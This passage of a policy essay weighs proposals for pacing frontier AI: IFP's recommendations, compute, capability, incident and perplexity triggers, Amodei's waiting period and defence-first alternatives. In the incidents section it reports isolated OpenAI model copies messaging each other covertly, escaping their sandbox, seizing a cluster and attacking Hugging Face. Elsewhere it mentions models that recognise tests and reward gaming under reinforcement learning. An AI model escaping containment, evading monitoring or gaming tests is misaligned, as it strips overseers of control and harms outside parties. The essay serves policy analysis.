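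A company in this position would keep its chips and go on using them. IFP says progress might still be much faster than it is today, as long as jumps the size of Mythos do not happen every day. The proposal would therefore cost far less than a shutdown, but it would be harder to enforce, because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as whether they are running.

The report's 23 recommendations are preparations for that decision, which IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies. It chose them by five criteria. A measure should

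- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

One recommendation is to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. Another is to form a consortium of government and industry to develop ways of verifying what data centres compute. It would lend hardware to researchers and run contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements undetected. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on such verification. It also cites an estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure data centre that could protect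 model weights. Both this estimate and the proposed CAISI budget are small compared with the cost of a chip ban.

The plan lacks a threshold, which IFP leaves to guidelines that CAISI would write. The choice of threshold matters a lot. METR estimates a roughly 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which would already have crossed a threshold of 1.5, but it is unclear whether it would have crossed a threshold of 2. Fist and Khan, who led the work, also wrote with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they were not certain pacing would do more good than harm.

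Company proposals have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework for regulation is much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a broader version of the same strategy. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well later. They would collect reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and test models. Hiring scarce specialists and setting up secure ways to share information take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock think this spending would be worthwhile even with a 95% chance of being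 wasted, because AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

They reject strict rules today because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an attempt to regulate home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. They consider the burden of light measures trivial. The reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

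This answers Barnett's worry about lead times for institutions, but only partly for hardware. Officials can draft a law in advance and hold it until it is needed, but monitored chips have to be designed, manufactured and installed in large numbers before they are of any use. Keeping the option of hardware controls open therefore requires building much of the hardware early.

### Testing the proposed triggers

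A useful trigger must be measurable by outsiders and hard for developers to evade. It must also occur early enough for the control to take effect.

| Trigger | Can outsiders measure it? | Ways round it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well, from chips and running time | Distillation, more efficient methods | Before training starts |
| Tested capabilities | Only with access to the model | Reworded thresholds, models that recognise tests | Depends on how low the threshold is |
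| Incidents | Only if someone reports them | Silence | Little or none for a sudden attack |
| Perplexity | Not yet in a way that allows comparison | More reinforcement learning, choice of test data | Before training, as a forecast |

**Training compute** is the easiest trigger to check. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days at 40% of full speed, and a cloud provider is very unlikely to miss a run that large. It is also one of the few triggers that can fire before the dangerous model exists.

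However, it no longer picks out the right models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used far less. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier. The main threshold in President Biden's order would have missed them.

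Training cost is no better as a measure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, which is quicker than passing a new law, but each update would still extend the rules to more companies.

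**Tested capabilities** track the actual danger much more closely. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But tests can mislead, and Mythos 5.2's outputs often include suspicions that it is being tested. Anthropic has also reworded two of its own thresholds.

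The more serious problem is that a trigger that fires only when a frontier model is already dangerous leaves too little time for a slow control, as in the power-grid example. The trigger therefore has to be a weaker capability that appears earlier.

The time-horizon formula shows how much weaker the trigger capability must be than the dangerous one. Suppose the danger begins at the 160-hour hacking horizon, and work on the control has to begin 12 months before a frontier model reaches it. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons grow 5.9-fold in 12 months, so the trigger should be about 27 hours. If the control takes 24 months and open models are only four months behind, work has to begin 20 months ahead, and the trigger falls to about eight hours. GPT-5.3 Codex had passed that level by early 2026 in the tests with the larger token limit.

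Some controls take so long to prepare that waiting for a trigger would make them late. Tamper-resistant meters need at least 5.5 years on Ansari's figures. For them to be ready before the first model with a 160-hour horizon, the trigger would have to be set at a horizon of 34 seconds, roughly what Lyptus Research measured for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Faster progress would also shorten the warning. If the doubling time for hacking capability halved just after the 27-hour trigger fired, the government would have six months instead of 12. Anyone who sets such a trigger should assume a shorter doubling time than the current one, and accept more false alarms.

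**Incidents** persuade people more than test scores do. In July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. IFP says the copies broke out of their sandbox, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Amodei cited this episode as one reason for wanting to slow down. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

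But outsiders can count only the incidents they hear about. IFP says neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that reports its failures diligently could still look more dangerous than one that hides them, so a trigger that punished every report would discourage reporting.

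Near misses inside a laboratory can give useful warning, especially of loss of control, but the first clear incident in an engineered pandemic may be the catastrophe itself. Incidents seem to be better triggers for an investigation, or a short halt at one company, than for a chip ban that takes two years to work.

### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI made its proposal on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit for perplexity and not to cross it until they can monitor their models better. A model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then

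loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

and perplexity is e^loss. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it gave the right token a probability of about 37%, taking a geometric average. At a loss of 0.76 the figure is 47%, and at 0.70 it is 50%.

A limit on perplexity is attractive because this one number seems to track many abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI observed new abilities in hacking and mathematics once losses fell below 0.8. The limit would also apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Developers can forecast a model's loss before training it, so the limit could stop a run before it starts, as a compute threshold can. Unlike a compute threshold, it would not go out of date whenever methods become more efficient.

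OpenAI itself listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes scores hard to compare, and OpenAI's own figures come from its private code. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, and it does not reflect gains from later training or longer reasoning. Loss also has an unknown minimum above zero, because text is never fully predictable. Near that minimum, a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in ability.

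Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law study, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own data, but objected to basing a limit on loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

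| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the strongest model in the table. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers could also game the measure once limits depended on it.

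These figures are hard to dismiss as rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, because OpenAI had conceded the main point. OpenAI's own curve also supports that point. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved enormously. A METR employee quoted there, speaking personally, still thinks perplexity is a better measure than compute alone, since much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

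Perplexity can also suddenly give less warning, as it did when OpenAI's losses began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026. And the proposal does not yet specify what would let developers proceed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggests that the first test should be whether humans can monitor the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found the plan did not define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it.

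Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors stationed inside companies. This is probably the best approach available, although it replaces a simple number with a judgement. If any one of these measures can start an inquiry, a developer has to evade all of them to avoid one. Using several measures also produces more false alarms, which are tolerable when they lead only to an inquiry but would do much more harm if they led to a chip ban.

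### Amodei's waiting period and the charge of capture

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing each much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. This avoids choosing a capability threshold. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, and has postponed training its next model from November to January.

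The wait limits how fast AI can improve itself. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The rule would also take effect quickly, because it binds companies under American law and needs no new chips.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's version, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date and the company itself decides which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, since Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing included a delay of more than a month among the risks, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Amodei's answer is permanent outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. They could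 check dates fairly easily, but would still find it difficult to separate safety research from capability research, since better methods for one often help the other. IFP's redirection of resources depends on the same distinction.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, sees such plans as regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. In August 2026 he called an earlier proposal for testing before release a "DMV for AI", arguing that models would wait in line, as people do at American vehicle-licensing offices, and China would win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, but Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were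 sincere.

A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it, so sincerity doesn't settle the charge of self-interest. Whether the charge is fair depends on which companies the rule burdens most. Compulsory testing for every developer would burden small companies most, so the charge has some merit there. A wait that applies only to frontier models mainly holds back the leaders, including Anthropic, and helps the companies catching up.

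The remaining concern is China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If two successive generations were each delayed by the full 60 to 90 days, the delay would total four to six months. The actual setback should be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Still, Sacks's worry about China is stronger than the accusation of capture.

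### Relying on defence

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI may help terrorists or hackers do catastrophic harm, but thinks governments should not try to contain that capability indefinitely. She separates two policy aims. A government may want to influence whichever models are the most advanced, which need enormous computing clusters. Or it may want to keep a fixed capability, such as help with engineering smallpox, away from everyone dangerous. The second aim gets harder every year because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

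Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability. Governments would use this time for measures such as preparing infrastructure companies for attacks, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying the spread of a capability for a limited time. So Toner does not object to a control that delays a capability for a year or two while governments finish a defence.

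If the forecast comes W months before a frontier model has the capability, the buffer lasts W + D, where D is the diffusion lag. Defence alone is enough if the countermeasure lead time M is no longer than that:

M ≤ W + D

For a company like Mozilla, the lag alone was enough. The slowest users of software, with an M of 24 months and a lag of four to seven months, need 17 to 20 months of warning. In the second half of 2024, someone would have had to foresee Mythos Preview's abilities. Biological defences, assumed earlier to take five years, need four and a half years of warning if the lag is six months.

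Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call controls on access brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint. If a single breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, the controls would fail at once, and a society relying on them would have no other protection. Resilience spreads protection over many systems and also works against attacks that involve no AI.

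Their best evidence comes from software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. The October 2026 wave suggests a further difficulty, because AI helped defenders find flaws faster than many of them could install the fixes.

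Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about liberty. Restrictions on AI companies fall on people who have not caused the harm, often before there is proof that it will happen, and emergency powers can bypass the usual checks. The US government once restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, yet encryption became the basis of online banking. They do not object to chip export controls, which they regard as a modest measure, but they think the controls do little to keep a capability out of circulation for more than a few months.

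Military planners have a version of this position too. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend neither racing for advanced AI nor restricting progress towards it. They want the United States to be able to withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made the Cold War more stable.

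The main objection to this is that some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. IFP proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software, and another project to rewrite critical code in a safer programming language before 2030. Both seem worthwhile, but neither could be finished in seven months. IFP also sees an imbalance in biology, because AI can supply the knowledge and practical skill that attackers mostly lack, but not the factories and equipment that defenders mostly lack.

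Toner largely concedes the point. She would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she does not claim that adaptation would work against an AI system that escapes control. Her argument is strong against permanent controls on a fixed capability, but it does not show that a temporary control is unnecessary when a specific defence is known to be arriving late.

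Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise a more practical difficulty. Resilience requires Congress to vote money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act, and the American government is not very good at this. A chip ban requires much less of the government. Someone who doubts that the defences will be built on time therefore has a reason to want controls, even if defence would be better in principle.

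### Dates, costs and trust

One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine that everyone learned the date of the danger and see who would change position.

If the risk arrived in mid-2027, there would be little case for new hardware, because no chip designed now could be ready. Barnett and Amodei would both have to rely on measures that work through existing companies and data centres. Toner would be much less confident in adaptation. Sacks, who said in 2025 that fears of superintelligence and mass unemployment were legitimate but hyped beyond the evidence, would lose his main reason for calling them hype. If the risk arrived in 2040, triggers would look far better, and most defences could be finished beforehand. The disputes over whether to start developing hardware now and how much to slow frontier AI are therefore largely about dates, and better measurement should narrow them.

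The Cairo Review and IFP would still disagree about how chip controls affect American companies, China's chip industry and the chance of cooperation. Evidence can only partly settle these disputes over the controls' drawbacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. IFP's criteria are useful here because they select measures that would be worth having even if the danger came late or not at all, so people could act without first agreeing on timing.

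Leicht, Sacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan also distrust government for reasons that don't depend on when AI risks arrive. Leicht fears that the state will be too powerful, Sacks fears that companies will capture it, and Kapoor and Narayanan worry about both its overreach and its incompetence. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch.

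The design of the rules might help with this, though more forecasting will not. An expiry date, a court that can review an order and a published standard for each trigger would limit misuse. Negotiating these would take time, which is a reason to do it before an emergency. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* shows that trust in companies is just as low. Amodei thinks careful operation can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

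### Talks between the United States and China

Strict controls on American companies alone would not last long. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months, so a halt much longer than that would let Chinese developers take the lead unless something slowed them too. Barnett reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that a dangerous model built anywhere threatens every country, and that neither government will hold back for long without knowing that the other is doing the same.

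The first reactions to the 2026 pacing proposals were not encouraging. After Amodei's September essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." China's reply was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

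The essay gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with each other first and with China afterwards, while keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China. IFP also recommends combining talks with tighter controls. It believes that better enforcement and action against distillation might, at best, extend the American lead to more than two years, which would give Washington time to be careful and something to bargain with. The Cairo Review argues that such controls are what prevents cooperation on safety. Both could be right, because a longer lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down but gives China less reason to believe that the offer is sincere.

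The two governments now have a channel in the AI dialogue of September 2026. IFP wants Washington to use it to develop common guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. Companies from both countries set a small precedent in 2024 by signing the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. But as of early December 2026, the governments had published neither a joint limit on training nor a plan for checking one.

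American companies could start adopting limits without a treaty. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pacing agreement that third parties could verify. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits inside the United States with today's technology. It expects that an agreement between rival states made now would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

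Past arms control gives some hope that such obstacles can be overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. American engineers also developed ways to detect nuclear explosions from a distance, which helped verify the test ban of 1963. For AI, Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by telling each other where their major data centres are. This would need no new chips, and each government could check part of the other's list by satellite.
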